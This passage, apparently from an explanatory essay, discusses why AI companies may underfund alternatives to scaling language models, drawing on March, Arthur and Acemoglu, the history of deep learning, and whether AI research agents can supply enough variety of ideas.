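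A recursive design is attractive because it can pass on results that an ordinary LLM mostly discards at each reasoning step. The main thing an ordinary LLM adds at each step is one token, and a choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries at most 17 bits. The model computes that token from a list of perhaps 4,000 numbers, which at 16 bits each come to 64,000 bits. Attention gives later steps access to some of the earlier working, but the final layers' results are mostly used only to choose the token.

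The gain reported for the small models Langford's group trained was equivalent to about 50 percent more training text. If that held for large models, it would cut training compute by a third.

On OpenAI's curve, using 1.5 times the compute lowers the prediction error by only about 2 percent. A user would barely notice this gain, but a company that spends $3 billion on training would save $1 billion if a better design gave the same result with two-thirds of the compute. Scaling and research are therefore partly interchangeable, because a better design is worth as much as the compute it replaces. However, a company knows the price of compute in advance but not how much a new design will save.

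Langford accepts that the focus on scale is understandable. He thinks people often find it hard to balance two goods, such as size and innovation, so they adopt one entirely and drop the other. He does not mention that a company might also decline to pay for the decisive test because its rivals would soon benefit from the result.

### Why companies may underfund alternatives

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), by the management scholar James March, describes the trade-off that Langford has in mind. Exploitation, or improving what an organisation already does, brings quick and fairly certain returns, while the returns from exploration are slow, uncertain and often negative. An organisation that learns from its own results will therefore keep shifting toward exploitation, even if this eventually ruins it.

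March also simulated an organisation of 50 people with beliefs about 30 facts. Each person gradually adopts the organisation's official beliefs, which change to match those of the people whose own beliefs are more accurate. When people adopted the official beliefs quickly, everyone soon agreed, and the organisation stopped learning before it had absorbed what the dissenters knew. It ended up knowing more when people learned slowly. The simulation covers a single organisation in an unchanging world, so it applies only loosely to a research field. But the AI field now trains newcomers very quickly in one approach, which is the condition under which March's organisation did worse.

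Researchers can also get stuck on an inferior approach even if each of them chooses sensibly. W. Brian Arthur (1989) analysed this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Suppose a method's value is its own merit plus one point for every 100 people already using it, because users write software, discover tricks and train students. LLMs have a merit of 5 and a rival has a merit of 8. If all 1,000 researchers work on LLMs, a newcomer will choose LLMs, because they are worth 15 and the rival is worth 8. If all 1,000 had started on the rival, it would be worth 18. The two methods become equally attractive once 350 researchers have switched to the rival, and after that everyone else has a reason to follow, but nobody gains by switching first.

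The history of AI gives mixed evidence on whether research gets locked in to one approach. Language researchers abandoned the LSTM for the Transformer within about two years, which counts against lock-in. But the Transformer suited the chips they already had, which a rival to it might not, and it quickly beat the LSTM on tests they already used.

Economists have a third explanation. In *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2012), Daron Acemoglu argued that markets support too little variety in research because later inventions replace earlier ones. If a company works today on a technology that will be useful in 15 years, someone else will probably improve on it before the company can sell it, so most of the benefit goes to others. Acemoglu thinks researchers who follow their own interests instead of profit partly correct this.

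The same problem arises over shorter periods. Suppose a decisive test of a new design costs $100 million and has a 10 percent chance of producing a method worth $5 billion to the industry. The test is worth $500 million on average, so somebody should run it. But if rivals copy the method within months and the company keeps only 15 percent of the value, the test is worth $75 million to that company, and it won't run it. If secrecy lets it keep 40 percent, the test is worth $200 million and goes ahead. The secrecy that hurts outside researchers can therefore encourage exploration inside a company. But secrecy may not protect the method for long. Sutskever expects that when one company releases something based on a new approach, others won't know how it works but will know that something different is possible, and will go looking.

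Deep learning is the standard example of a neglected approach that succeeded. As Lu and colleagues write, it spent decades as a minority programme that most researchers had discarded. In the early 2000s, leading machine learning conferences preferred other methods, while a few groups, including those of Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and LeCun in New York, kept working on neural networks with modest public grants. In 2012 Sutskever, then Hinton's student, helped create AlexNet, which he told Patel took two GPUs.

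This history supports both sides. Concentration on other methods probably delayed deep learning but did not stop it, and continuing to research it cost very little. Deep learning is also an unusual case, because most minority research programmes of the same period went nowhere and are now largely forgotten.

Sutskever uses AlexNet to argue that researchers can still explore new ideas with modest compute. He added that no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, which he guessed would equal about two of today's. Patel objected that people adopted the Transformer gradually, as it worked at larger and larger scale, so a laboratory with 50 ideas and little compute might not know which one was the next Transformer. Sutskever agreed with this history but said his company had enough compute to convince itself and others that its ideas worked. The compute needed to find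 an idea may have changed little since 2012, while the compute needed to show that it beats the best existing models has risen enormously.

Private money is available for some alternatives to language models. AMI raised more than $1 billion for world models. But investors in such companies need enormous returns, and a design that saves a third of the training compute, or a theory that explains why networks generalise, is unlikely to provide them. If Acemoglu's argument is right, markets are likely to neglect these projects, and public grants and university researchers matter most for them.

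### Automated research

AI agents may change these costs. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026. The estimate covers everything from routine engineering to new ideas, so it does not show how much of the exploration Claude led. Jeff Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, wants to automate the whole cycle of experiments.

Automation cuts the cost of labour far more than the cost of computing, so it helps most with small experiments. A small test of a new idea might need $20,000 of a researcher's time and $2,000 of compute. If agents do 90 percent of the labour at negligible cost, the price falls from $22,000 to $4,000, and a university group can try five times as many ideas. For a full-scale test that needs $500,000 of labour and $20 million of compute, the same saving cuts the price by only about 2 percent. Automation therefore makes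 exploration cheaper for almost everyone, but only the companies that own the chips can prove that an idea works at scale.

Those companies also have the best agents. Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude for its August result on the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI used an internal model for Navier-Stokes. Outsiders get such models later, if at all. Because prices fall quickly, a university may easily be able to afford last year's best research agent. That would be a big improvement on what it has now, but the companies would still have a head start on any idea that researchers can find only with the newest models.

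A more basic doubt is whether agents will explore at all. Patel asked Sutskever what a company would gain from a million copies of him. Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because a research group needs "people who think differently". He added that LLMs from different companies resemble one another because they learned from the same text. *Artificial Hivemind* also found that different companies' chatbots give similar answers.

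Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding an unusual idea that works. If they think independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. If they are so alike that they amount to 20 independent thinkers, the chance is 2 percent, and a company could gain very little by buying more of them.

As a remedy, Sutskever suggested making agents compete, so that an agent that sees others trying one approach has a reason to try another. Nobody has shown that this produces the kind of variety a research field has, but testing it on small problems would take few resources. In the meantime, people can supply some of the variety. Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes contrasted the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt, with Alpöge's months of work with Claude. Alpöge's problem was harder, and he chose where to look,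 having thought about it since his student days.
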